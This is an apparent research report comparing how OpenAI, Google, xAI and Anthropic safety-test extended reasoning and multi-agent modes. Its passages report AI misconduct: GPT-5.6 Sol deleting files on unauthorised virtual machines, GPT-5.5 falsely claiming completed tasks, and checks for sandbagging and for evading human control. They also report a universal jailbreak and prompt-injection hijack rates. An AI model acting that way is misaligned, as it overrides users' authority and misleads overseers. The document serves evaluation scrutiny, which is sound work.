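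The post originally said that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had commented on this before, and it left open what Pro was. A commenter pointed to OpenAI's statement about o3-pro, and the authors' reply added the "strong proxies" passage from the GPT-5 card. The correction to the post said that the practice went back at least to o3-pro, that others had already objected to it, and that the Pro models were probably the Thinking models with extra software around them. The post kept its main recommendation that a team of one to three people test such systems independently after release. It also noted that OpenAI had tested GPT-5 Pro on biology because of the nearby threshold. Outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro called for the same treatment, or whether OpenAI had tested it privately.

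The post is better evidence of a gap in disclosure than of a dangerous gap in capability. One accidental run suggests that Pro was good at reading figures, which is a much less dangerous ability than helping someone make a weapon. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in biology and cybersecurity, so testing Pro could have changed a rating only by showing that Pro had reached Critical, the next level up, or High in AI self-improvement, the third category OpenAI tracks.

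### GPT-5.5 Pro: separate tests and scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 23, 2026) again calls the standard results "strong proxies" for Pro, but adds the qualifier "generally". OpenAI tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture". Most of these tests were in biology, and one was in cybersecurity.

The table shows OpenAI's numerical results and the level it had chosen as a sign of concern for each test.

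| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General biochemistry | 30.97% | 32.32% | 39.26% | a rise of 30 points |
| Picking the protein that binds to a target | 3.46% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
| Designing DNA that binds to given proteins | 12.82% | 13.82% | 16.5% | 80% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | below 80% | below 80% | 81.67% | 80%, the expert consensus score |

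On biochemistry, the standard mode improved by 1.35 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI called "only modest improvement". Switching GPT-5.5 from standard to Pro added 6.94 points, about five times as much. Neither gain came close to the 30 points that would have led OpenAI to investigate further, but the standard scores alone understated what the strongest setting could do. The card gives no biochemistry score for GPT-5.4 Pro, so it doesn't show how much Pro improved between releases.

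The laboratory knowledge test is the only one in the table where Pro passed a threshold that the standard mode did not. Pro answered 49 of the 60 questions correctly (81.67%), one more than the expert score of 80%. OpenAI reported this result in a sentence below the chart but not in the chart itself.

How OpenAI counts refusals also affects scores on this test more than the difference between modes seems to. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% when refusals counted as failures and 83.8% when they counted as correct answers. With refusals counted as correct, the standard version of GPT-5.5 also scored above 80%. GPT-5.5's rating didn't depend on this result because OpenAI was already treating the model as High in biology.

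The protein test was too hard to reveal much about Pro. Each task offered five similar candidates, only one of which worked, and the model wasn't told how many to choose. Picking one at random would succeed 20% of the time, so scores near zero probably mean the model usually chose several candidates or none. Extra attempts help little when each one is very unlikely to succeed. The DNA test left more room for improvement, and Pro did score slightly higher, but it remained far below the level of concern.

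In cybersecurity, OpenAI ran both modes on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit known flaws in web applications, and reported that both performed "slightly higher than previous models". OpenAI didn't run its set of professional hacking challenges on Pro because the standard mode already solved nearly all of them, which was a reasonable way to save money.

The standard mode's cyber tests also captured some of the benefits of parallel thinking. On simulated networks, OpenAI gave the model 16 trials at each scenario and counted a pass if any succeeded. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios. Because this scoring is equivalent to running 16 attempts in parallel and always picking the best one, a separate Pro run would probably have added little.

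OpenAI checked for the Critical level with its own system, VulnLMP, which let GPT-5.5 pursue many lines of investigation at once, sometimes for days, in widely used software, including web browsers. The model found credible memory flaws and gained partial control in some cases, but it never produced a complete working exploit without help. These runs did not use the commercial Pro mode, but they probably used far more computation than a typical Pro answer. They are stronger evidence for ruling out the Critical level than a Pro score on a set of short challenges would be.

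The card lists no comparable separate tests of Pro's behaviour. The card's results for disallowed content, false claims and misaligned actions are for GPT-5.5, and its text on safeguards mentions no separate test of Pro. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. The published results don't show whether Pro's selector rejects such answers or favours them.

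Even the standard mode's tests didn't always use the released configuration. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints that differed slightly from the final model, and planned to repeat the tests on the released version. AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify the final set-up.

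### GPT-5.6: effort curves and teams of agents

OpenAI gave a limited group access to GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and promised to update the system card when the models became generally available. OpenAI released them generally on July 9. The release introduced "ultra", a setting that uses four agents, and "max", an effort level that gives the model more time than the previous highest level. OpenAI also sold a Pro version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models.

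At launch, OpenAI published scores for Sol both with and without ultra on three benchmarks. The last column is calculated from those scores.

| Benchmark | Sol | Sol with ultra | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding software flaws) | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |

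OpenAI also charted results for 16 agents on BrowseComp and SEC-Bench Pro. It reported that adding agents improved results and reduced the time taken on all three benchmarks, but used more tokens. The gains from four agents were small in percentage points, partly because Sol was already near the maximum score on two of the benchmarks.

SEC-Bench Pro measures a skill useful to attackers. Its 183 tasks involve real flaws in the software that browsers use to run JavaScript, so ultra's advantage amounts to about six more flaws. OpenAI put this comparison in its launch announcement. The text of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes SEC-Bench Pro but mentions neither ultra nor Sol Pro. It also contains no statement like the one about "strong proxies" in the GPT-5.5 card. It describes differences in safeguards between the three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, but none for Pro or ultra.

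The card is much more informative about reasoning effort. OpenAI replaced many single scores with curves that show how performance changes as the model thinks for longer, so readers can see how much a single agent gains from more reasoning and whether the gains are levelling off. But single-agent curves can't show how well four agents perform when they share the work.

Some tests in the card used more than one ordinary run. OpenAI ran VulnLMP again, and Sol got further than GPT-5.5. Sol used one memory flaw to gain some control, where GPT-5.5 had only crashed the program, but it still didn't produce a complete exploit. SecureBio also gave Sol a long scientific task, which it carried out partly by coordinating subagents. This is the closest the card's text comes to describing a test of multi-agent work, but the assessment was manual and didn't compare the result with a single agent's.

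In its self-improvement testing, OpenAI also used a high-compute system to produce a range of strong solutions to 72 machine-learning problems. It then ran models without that system and ranked their solutions against the strong ones. The published score compares the ordinary set-up with the high-compute one, but it doesn't measure how close the high-compute system comes to OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement.

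Sol's result on one biology test was close enough to a warning level to raise the same question that led OpenAI to test GPT-5 Pro. Sol received 5,000 examples of modified virus shells used to deliver genes, with known results, and predicted how well another 1,000 would assemble. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.529 with the real results, compared with 0.288 for a simple baseline. OpenAI had set 0.600 as a preliminary sign of Critical capability.

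An agent can check its methods against the 5,000 known examples before submitting predictions, and extra attempts tend to help most on tasks with that kind of feedback, so a run with ultra or Pro would have been informative. A higher score wouldn't necessarily have put Sol in the Critical category. OpenAI bases that decision on several tests and expert judgement, and Sol was also below the warning levels on the other two tests.

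OpenAI tentatively linked one change in behaviour to high reasoning effort. It replayed past internal coding sessions with Sol in place of the earlier model and looked for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one case from real internal use, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed files. OpenAI suspected that the increase came partly from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, which its staff use widely. The card doesn't break the rate down by effort level, so its figures can't confirm this.

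### The August 2026 testing rule

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT's chat window, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. According to the card for this update, OpenAI ran safety tests, such as those for disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most use happens there. It ran capability tests at maximum effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities".

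This makes sense for capability, where the main danger is underestimating the system. But "upper bound" is too strong. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described its GPT-5.6 results as a lower bound. Maximum effort is the highest setting for one agent, but more agents, parallel attempts or better tools could still raise the score. It may also not be the best setting for a single agent. On one test in which models train other models, OpenAI found that higher effort sometimes worsened results by leading models to focus too narrowly on the evaluation.

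The case for testing behaviour at the lowest effort is mixed. The August update gave paying users a slider to choose how much effort ChatGPT puts into an answer, and the behaviour scores cover only its lowest end. For refusals, that may be the more cautious end to test. OpenAI has argued since GPT-5 that reasoning helps models follow its safety policies, so a model that barely reasons should do worst. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the August version's responses met OpenAI's policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the new version with real users.

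For agents that act on a user's behalf, the lowest effort may be the least cautious setting to test, because a model that stops early has less opportunity to overstep. The July card had linked overstepping to the highest efforts. The August rule did less harm than it might have because it applied to chat models, and the coding products kept the July versions. If applied to coding agents, the same rule could miss the behaviour that most worried OpenAI.

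### What changed between 2025 and late 2026

OpenAI has become more cautious about what its tests prove. With GPT-5, it treated standard results as strong evidence of how Pro would behave. In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, it warned that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. That warning could apply to multi-agent work, which both Astra and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, support.

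OpenAI's capability tests have moved closer to the strongest configurations it sells. In 2025, the company made an exception to its usual practice and tested GPT-5 Pro on biology. By mid-2026, it was publishing results across effort levels, testing capability at maximum effort, and running days-long searches for the most severe cyber abilities. These tests make it less likely that a large gain from longer reasoning would go unnoticed, but they provide less evidence about the selectors and teams of agents in OpenAI's products.

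OpenAI has made less progress on testing behaviour. It chose not to repeat its behaviour tests on GPT-5 Pro, and the separate Pro results it published for GPT-5.5 covered only capability. The GPT-5.6 card gives a possible reason to test behaviour at high effort, but the August rule calls for running those tests at the lowest effort.

OpenAI has also become less open about what it did and didn't test. In the GPT-5 card, it explained why it had skipped most tests of Pro and why it had made an exception for biology. The GPT-5.5 card went further and included scores. The text of the GPT-5.6 card doesn't explain how its results apply to Sol Pro or ultra, even though OpenAI was selling both. The high-compute cyber tests may have made separate ones unnecessary. But Brundage asked in 2025 that OpenAI say when it has skipped an assessment and why, and the GPT-5.6 card provides less of that information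 than the GPT-5 card did.

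## How have Google and other developers tested their deepest modes?

In August 2025, Google ran a full set of dangerous-capability tests on an extended mode and published the results in a separate model card. OpenAI repeated only its biology tests on GPT-5 Pro that month. Google's card remains the most detailed public account of how an extended mode compares with its standard model.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

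Gemini 2.5 Deep Think uses parallel thinking to explore several hypotheses at once. At the time, Google tested its most powerful models at regular intervals and also tested any model that might be an unusually large advance. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the mode qualified for full testing because of "exceptional differences" from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard model.

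Those differences were easy to see on ordinary benchmarks. The last column below is calculated from the two scores and shows how much of the gap between the standard model's score and 100% the mode closed.

| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Deep Think | Shortfall made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 21.6% | 34.8% | 17% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 31.6% | 60.7% | 43% |
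| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.0% | 99.2% | 93% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 74.2% | 87.6% | 52% |

The olympiad comparison may even be unfair to Deep Think. Deep Think's score is for one attempt, whereas the scores Google took from MathArena, a site that tests models on mathematics competitions, are the best of 32 attempts. If 2.5 Pro's score also came from MathArena, as seems likely, the standard model got about half as many points with 32 attempts as Deep Think did with one.

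The most important safety result concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold, which is set below the critical capability level, but Google couldn't yet tell whether it had also reached the critical level. A model at that level significantly helps a poorly resourced actor with scientific protocols and so makes a mass-casualty attack substantially more achievable.

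Deep Think beat Google's previous best model on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry test in the card, but Google uses these tests mainly to rule out danger, since a model that fails them is less likely to be useful to an attacker. The main evidence came from eight experts inside Google and seven outside it, who worked through attack scenarios and estimated how much the model would improve an attacker's chances. They thought it helped substantially more than web search with some stages of an attack. Independent testers, whose results were still interim at release, found that the model's answers contained technical detail that was sometimes usable but mixed with errors only an expert would notice.

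Google doesn't say whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the CBRN alert threshold, but the card suggests that it hadn't. For cybersecurity, Google notes that the alert threshold was "originally reached by Gemini 2.5 Pro" and that Deep Think still met it. Google makes no such remark about CBRN, and it added safeguards in response to the new finding. If that reading is right, Deep Think is a public example of an extended mode triggering a warning that its standard model had not. Using the standard model's results as a proxy would have missed the warning. Extrapolating from its success rate over repeated attempts wouldn't have helped either, because the finding rested on expert judgement.

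Google released the mode anyway, treating it as if it might have reached the critical level. It added measures to stop the model from giving dangerous answers, limited how often customers could use it, and set up automated monitoring that passed suspicious use to human reviewers, who could have accounts disabled. Red teams tried to break these protections. Before launch, Google's internal safety council reviewed the argument that the protections were sufficient. The capability tests ran without the new protections.

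### Smaller gains in hacking and machine-learning research

In the other risk areas, Deep Think was much closer to the standard model. On one set of hacking challenges, it solved 73 of 76 easy tasks, all 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones. Google didn't consider this a substantial improvement on earlier models. On a second set of 48 challenges, Deep Think did better than 2.5 Pro but solved only 4 of the 12 hardest.

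Google's scoring may explain part of the small difference. In the first set, a challenge counted as solved if any of 10 or 20 attempts succeeded. In the second, 2.5 Pro had 50 attempts at each challenge and Deep Think had between 32 and 50. This scoring already gives the standard model much of the benefit that parallel thinking could offer, as did OpenAI's 16 trials on simulated networks. The near-tie is therefore good evidence about a persistent attacker who can run the standard model many times, but weaker evidence about how the two modes compare on a single request.

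Google tested machine-learning research skills with RE-Bench, a set of seven engineering tasks that take people several hours each. It left out two tasks because they needed internet access. Deep Think averaged 0.96, where 1 is the score of a reference solution written by a person. This was roughly the same as 2.5 Pro, with better results on some tasks and worse on others. The scoring estimates what a model could achieve in 32 hours of total working time, and a mode that thinks for longer before each step may run fewer experiments in that time.

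Google also tested skills a model would need to undermine human control. Deep Think solved 3 of 11 challenges that required it to understand and exploit its own situation, and 1 of 4 that required it to act without being noticed. Neither result came near a critical level.

The mode nearly doubled the olympiad score, reached a new alert threshold in CBRN and made almost no difference in machine-learning research. Nobody could have predicted this pattern from the mathematics results, and testing only one area, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 Pro, would have shown only part of it.

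### Extra training and a preliminary implementation

The paired scores don't isolate the effect of extra computation, because Google also trained the mode further. It used new reinforcement-learning methods, with more data on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving, and a curated collection of solutions to mathematics problems. The olympiad gain could come as much from that collection as from parallel thinking. Google doesn't report a run of the newly trained model without parallel thinking, which would have separated the effect of the training from that of parallel thinking.

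The extra training strengthens the case for testing Deep Think separately, because running even a perfect copy of Google's selector on 2.5 Pro wouldn't have reproduced the mode.

Google also disclosed that its dangerous-capability tests used "a preliminary implementation of the Deep Think algorithm". The released version had a slightly different thinking prompt and changes to the serving set-up that helped it handle longer outputs. Google didn't believe these differences meaningfully affected its assessment, but it published no comparison of the two versions.

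The prompt change could have moved scores in either direction. The serving change is more likely to have made the released version stronger, because the hardest tasks tend to produce the longest outputs, and a system that handles long outputs better should lose fewer answers partway through. The effect may well have been small, but rerunning a few hard tasks on the final version would have settled the question. Google had access to that version, since it took the mathematics and programming scores from the Gemini app. The card therefore reports benchmark results for the released version but most of its dangerous-capability results for an earlier one.

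According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, the public mode was a faster variant of the model that had reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad. The gold-medal version took hours to solve its problems, and Google gave it only to a selected group of mathematicians and researchers. The public version's 60.7% is a bronze-medal score. Restricting access to the slower version reduced the chance of misuse, but the results in the card cover only the faster one.

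### The February 2026 upgrade

As of early November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's index of its published cards, listed a separate card for only one Deep Think release, 2.5 Deep Think. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, Deep Think became an optional setting of that model, and Google published its few results for the mode in the standard model's card.

That arrangement became a problem when Google updated the mode without updating the card. Google announced "a major upgrade" in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, which Willison (2026) linked to under the same title on February 12, 2026. Google AI Ultra subscribers could use it in the Gemini app, and Google offered selected researchers, engineers and companies access through its developer interface. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools.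 The Humanity's Last Exam score was 13.6 points higher than that of 2.5 Deep Think, which Google had considered exceptional enough for a full evaluation.

Google published no safety results with the upgrade. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the system card and wrote that it "seems nuts" not to produce one after such a jump in capability. He also worried that companies will learn to publish nothing if only those that disclose risks are criticized.

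Zvi Mowshowitz gives the fullest account of Google's reply in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. He reports that Google had to correct its first statement. Google then said that the upgrade's added capability didn't trigger any requirement under its safety framework, but that it had run additional safety tests and would share them shortly. Mowshowitz was glad that Google had run the tests, but he called both the delay and the claim that they weren't required "unacceptable".

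Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed with the critics' diagnosis. He thought the AI industry hadn't adjusted to a world in which "intelligence is a function of inference compute". Anyone willing to write the supporting software and pay for enough computation could already get much better results than Deep Think's from existing models. He proposed that developers estimate what a model could do with, for example, $1,000 of computation and good supporting software. If Google had done that for Gemini 3 Pro, he argued, releasing Deep Think probably wouldn't have changed the safety assessment much, except by making such software easier for casual users to get.

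Mowshowitz replied that if Google's software was no better than what outsiders could build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with similar software when it released that model, and if it was better, the new mode needed its own tests. He added that a product can make an attacker more capable even if the same result was already possible, because working out how to spend $1,000 well is a large part of the difficulty. Brown's proposal would still require testing at high computation when the standard model is released, but Brown gave no sign that Google had done it then.

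Both men also argued from the false assumption that the upgraded mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, whose safety results were public. Mowshowitz later learned that it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a new model that Google released a week after the upgrade. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, instead describes the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation of 3.1 Pro. On either account, the improvement didn't come only from running an old model for longer.

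ARC-AGI-2 scores suggest that most of the improvement came from the new model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% in standard mode, which Google described as more than double Gemini 3 Pro's score, so Gemini 3 Pro must have scored below 39%. Deep Think scored 84.6%. The new standard model therefore accounts for more than four-fifths of the rise, and Deep Think added the last 7.5 points. For the week between the two releases, the public had no safety results for either the extended mode or the standard model underneath it, so nobody outside Google could even use the standard model's results as a proxy for the extended mode's.

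### Deep Think in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, published on February 19, 2026, reports a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode", which found that the model had reached no critical capability level. The tested mode was probably the version released a week earlier, but the card doesn't identify it as such.

In CBRN, Google found that the mode could give highly accurate and usable information but not complete enough instructions for the critical stages, and placed the model below the alert threshold. This is puzzling, because the older and weaker 2.5 Deep Think had reached a CBRN alert threshold six months earlier. Google probably changed its tests or the threshold, since Google DeepMind issued a new version of its framework in September 2025, between the two releases. A loss of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The 3.1 Pro card doesn't mention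 the earlier alert, or whether Google ever determined that 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level. It notes only that Google continues to deploy safeguards in this area.

On RE-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode averaged 1.27, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, half the 94 seconds of the human reference solution. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had solved consistently. In tests of manipulation, its strongest effect on people's beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6 relative to a comparison without AI, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. Google placed all of these results below its alert thresholds. Because the comparisons change the model as well as the mode, they don't show what Deep Think contributed.

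Cybersecurity is the exception. Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold there, so Google did extra testing and ran 3.1 Pro both with and without Deep Think. It reported that, after accounting for inference costs, the model performed "considerably worse" with Deep Think. Even at high levels of computation, the results showed no sign that Deep Think made the model more capable.

The first finding means that an attacker with a fixed budget would do better to spend it on the standard mode. The second is stronger, because it suggests that even an attacker with unlimited money would gain nothing from Deep Think. Together they support a proxy argument for hacking with 3.1 Pro, and unlike OpenAI's "strong proxies", they come from testing both modes.

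Google doesn't explain the result. Extra computation seems to help with hacking largely because agents can act on feedback, but Deep Think uses more computation to think before each action. If it can take fewer actions on the same budget, the standard mode could make more progress.

Readers have to take the finding largely on trust, because Google doesn't name the tests or give scores, costs, budgets or numbers of attempts for either mode. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examines safety documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Meta's report on its Muse Spark model. He argues that an outside reader should be able to trace a path from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, and from there to safeguards and remaining risk. Google doesn't provide the measurements behind its cyber comparison, which a single chart of success against cost for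 each mode would have supplied. Mowshowitz complained more broadly that the card gave only "quick summaries" for a model that might be among the world's best. For further detail, Google refers readers to its safety report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro.

In the four areas other than cyber, Google labels its results "Deep Think mode" and gives none for the standard mode, so the extended mode serves as a proxy for the standard one. That is reasonable for questions of knowledge, such as most of the CBRN tests, where more thinking seldom does much harm. It is less reliable for RE-Bench, where a model has to run experiments under a time limit and where 2.5 Deep Think had done worse than the standard model on some tasks. If Deep Think can be the weaker mode for hacking, it might also be weaker for machine-learning research, and the RE-Bench score of 1.27 might not be the model's best.

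### Gemini 4

When Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to developers, businesses and consumers on October 13, 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), it also published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report runs to more than ninety pages, about ten times the length of the 3.1 Pro card. It has a general section on elicitation, with further elicitation sections for cybersecurity and manipulation, and it covers independent testing in each area of misuse. For CBRN, it also discusses whether the model noticed that it was being tested and deliberately did badly.

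Google announced a stronger model two weeks later, on October 28. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, promoted its "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". These abilities have gained the most from larger token budgets in AISI's tests, so the budget and mode Google chose for its safety tests matter more for Carbon than for a model sold mainly for conversation. The November 5 version of Google's index of model cards had an entry for Argon but not yet for Carbon. Google made Carbon generally available on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

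### xAI's multi-agent mode

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sold multi-agent versions of its Grok models under the name Heavy. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, doesn't use that name, but it covers a model that runs in either a single-agent or a multi-agent mode. xAI doesn't disclose how many agents take part or how they combine their work.

For some tests of behaviour, xAI published results for the two modes side by side. Lower is better in every row.

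| Test | Single agent | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Complying after a jailbreak in the user's message | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Complying after a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Changing an answer to suit a user's mistaken suggestion | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Giving different answers to users with opposite beliefs | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Error in stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam | 0.19 | 0.26 |

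Most of the differences are too small to interpret, especially after rounding. The jailbreak rate appears to double, for example, but the unrounded figures could be almost equal. The difference in the last row is more substantial. xAI asked the model how confident it was in each answer, grouped the answers by confidence, and compared each group's confidence with its accuracy. The multi-agent mode's error was about a third larger than the single agent's, though both were far below the older Grok 4's 0.58. Users of the stronger mode may therefore have a little more reason to doubt its stated confidence.

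xAI left out the multi-agent mode where the model acts on a user's behalf. A single agent carried out 30% of the explicitly malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a set that includes fraud and cybercrime, and hidden instructions in the material it was reading hijacked it in 33% of AgentDojo tests. Both rates are far higher than the refusal and jailbreak rates above, and the multi-agent column is blank for both. xAI gives no reason. It does explain a third gap: a test of honesty under pressure requires special system prompts, which interfere with the instructions given to each subagent. The explanation is credible, and it points to a practical obstacle, because evaluators built many existing tests for one model with one prompt.

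xAI reported only single-agent results for dangerous capabilities, and these were already high in biology. A single agent scored 54% on a virology test where experts averaged 22%, and it matched the human score of 79% on troubleshooting laboratory protocols. It scored 66% on reading scientific figures, compared with 77% for people. xAI concluded that the model did worse than people on both figures and questions about genetic cloning, but in its own table the model scored 67% on cloning and people scored 60%.

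The gap in figure-reading is small enough that a few extra points from the multi-agent mode could have changed the conclusion. A modest gain in hacking, where the single agent solved 53% of the challenges in CyBench, could have changed it too. xAI reasoned that Grok 4.20 didn't substantially increase cyber risk because it didn't exceed the best existing models, but xAI made that comparison with the weaker of the two modes it was selling. When OpenAI added three agents to GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of software flaws it found rose slightly. Grok's gain might have been just as slight, but xAI published no results that would confirm this.

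xAI writes in the card that it evaluated the model in both settings. It published results on the multi-agent mode's behaviour but not on its dangerous capabilities, which it may have measured as well. OpenAI's separate tests of GPT-5.5 Pro, by contrast, covered only capability. Of these developers, only Google has published both kinds of result for an extended mode. They appear in the 2.5 Deep Think card, which also compares how often that mode and the standard one produced content that broke Google's policies.

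### Repeated attempts in Anthropic's tests

A developer can also allow for parallel thinking without testing a product mode, by giving the standard model several attempts in its ordinary safety tests. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares seven companies' methods as of July 2025, Anthropic discussed parallel computing for some evaluations and reported pass@5, the rate at which at least one of five attempts succeeds, for its long virology tasks. OpenAI gave models 12 attempts at hacking challenges and took the majority answer of 32 on multiple-choice biology questions. The other five companies either mentioned no such techniques or reported no dangerous-capability tests.

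Pass@5 has an advantage over testing a commercial mode because it doesn't depend on the quality of a selector. A pass@5 score below the level of concern is good evidence that any mode that makes five similar attempts and picks one would also score below that level.

Pass@5 is weaker evidence about a mode that makes 50 attempts, lets its lines of reasoning build on each other, or runs on weights trained for the purpose, as 2.5 Deep Think did. In the olympiad results, the standard model probably scored well below a single Deep Think answer, even with 32 attempts. Pass@5 also measures only capability, not behaviour.

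### The published tests compared

The table covers the extended modes and repeated-attempt tests for which the developers' practice is on record. "Not stated" means the developer's safety document does not address the point.

| Developer | Mode | Tested separately? | Areas covered | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | In part | Biology and some cybersecurity | Scores for both modes; standard results as "strong proxies" for the rest |
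| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and ultra (July 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Ultra scores on three benchmarks, in the launch announcement |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Yes, in its own card | CBRN, cybersecurity, machine-learning research, deceptive alignment and content safety | Scores, numbers of attempts, the CBRN alert and differences from the released version |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro with Deep Think (from November 2025) | Yes, in the standard model's card | Frontier safety tests | A statement that results were "consistent" with the original assessment |
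| Google | Upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 12, 2026) | Yes, according to Google | None published at launch | No results until the 3.1 Pro card a week later |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think (February 19, 2026) | Yes, in the standard model's card | CBRN, cybersecurity, manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment | Short summaries with a few scores; a comparison of both modes for cybersecurity only, without figures |
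| xAI | Grok 4.20 multi-agent (April 2026) | In part | Refusals, jailbreaks, sycophancy and confidence; dangerous capabilities not stated | Six paired scores and a reason for one omission |
| Anthropic | Repeated attempts in ordinary tests (as of July 2025) | Not a product mode | Biology, among others | Pass@5 on long virology tasks |

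## When does a result on the standard mode hold for the extended one?

A developer that tests only the standard mode needs a reason to think the results also apply to the extended mode. OpenAI gave its reason in one sentence, calling GPT-5's standard results strong proxies for Pro. The full argument has more steps, and some of them concern the test rather than the mode.

### The proxy argument in four premises

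1. The extended mode runs on the same weights as the standard mode, so it has the same knowledge.
2. The mode only searches more, without adding any new skill.
3. People who want to misuse the standard model could build similar software around it.
4. The developer's test of the standard model drew out everything that such software could draw out.

If all four are true, a safe result on the standard model also covers the extended mode.

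Premise 3 explains why a developer should have made premise 4 true. A test meant to rule out serious misuse has to account for determined misusers, who won't stop at one attempt on the default setting. Noam Brown reasoned similarly about Deep Think. But the fact that a developer should have tested this way is no evidence that it did.

### Whether the test went far enough

Premise 4 is the easiest to doubt, because developers rarely claim it. OpenAI again describes its capability results for GPT-6 Astra as a lower bound, and a lower bound on one configuration can't by itself rule out further capabilities in a stronger one.

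The cybersecurity tests in the same system card suggest how much the set-up can matter. The security company Irregular ran Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts then ran Astra at the "ultra" setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents but no expert guidance. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, though on a build that turned out to lack some protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours.

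The two sets of tests used different targets, tools and time limits, so the subagents may not explain why the results differed. Still, Irregular's results alone would have given OpenAI much weaker grounds for rating Astra Critical in cybersecurity.

The best reply is that a developer can make premise 4 true by running a more demanding test, as OpenAI did here with 64 subagents. That is sixteen times the default of four in GPT-5.6's ultra mode, so a separate test of the four-agent product would have added little. But OpenAI describes no comparable run for biology, so a developer may be justified in using the proxy argument for one area of risk and not for another.

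### Whether outsiders could build the same thing

The first of two objections to premise 3 is that outsiders can't fully rebuild a mode whose reasoning they can't see. The developer's selector may be able to compare the full reasoning behind each attempt and so choose better than theirs.

Lacking the developer's selector matters less for hacking, where an attacker can try each exploit. On other tasks, an attacker can ask the model to justify each answer and use a home-made selector to compare the justifications. The disadvantage is probably greatest on open-ended questions, such as whether an untried laboratory plan would work. The developer could use its real selector in the test, but then it would in effect be testing the extended mode.

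The other objection, which Mowshowitz raised about Deep Think, is that a ready-made mode helps people who couldn't build the software themselves. OpenAI's High threshold in biology covers helping novices create known threats, while its Critical threshold covers helping experts create new ones, or a model completing the whole process without people. The objection is stronger at High because a novice probably wouldn't build the software, whereas an expert team might well do so.

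But the testers are experts too. If they gave the standard model the best set-up they could devise and it still fell short of High, a convenient product that does no more than their set-up would also fall short. In that case, convenience lets more people reach a given level of help without raising that level. This still matters for deciding how closely to monitor a product, but it undermines the test result only if the testers did less than the product does, in which case premise 4 fails.

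### Whether the weights are really the same

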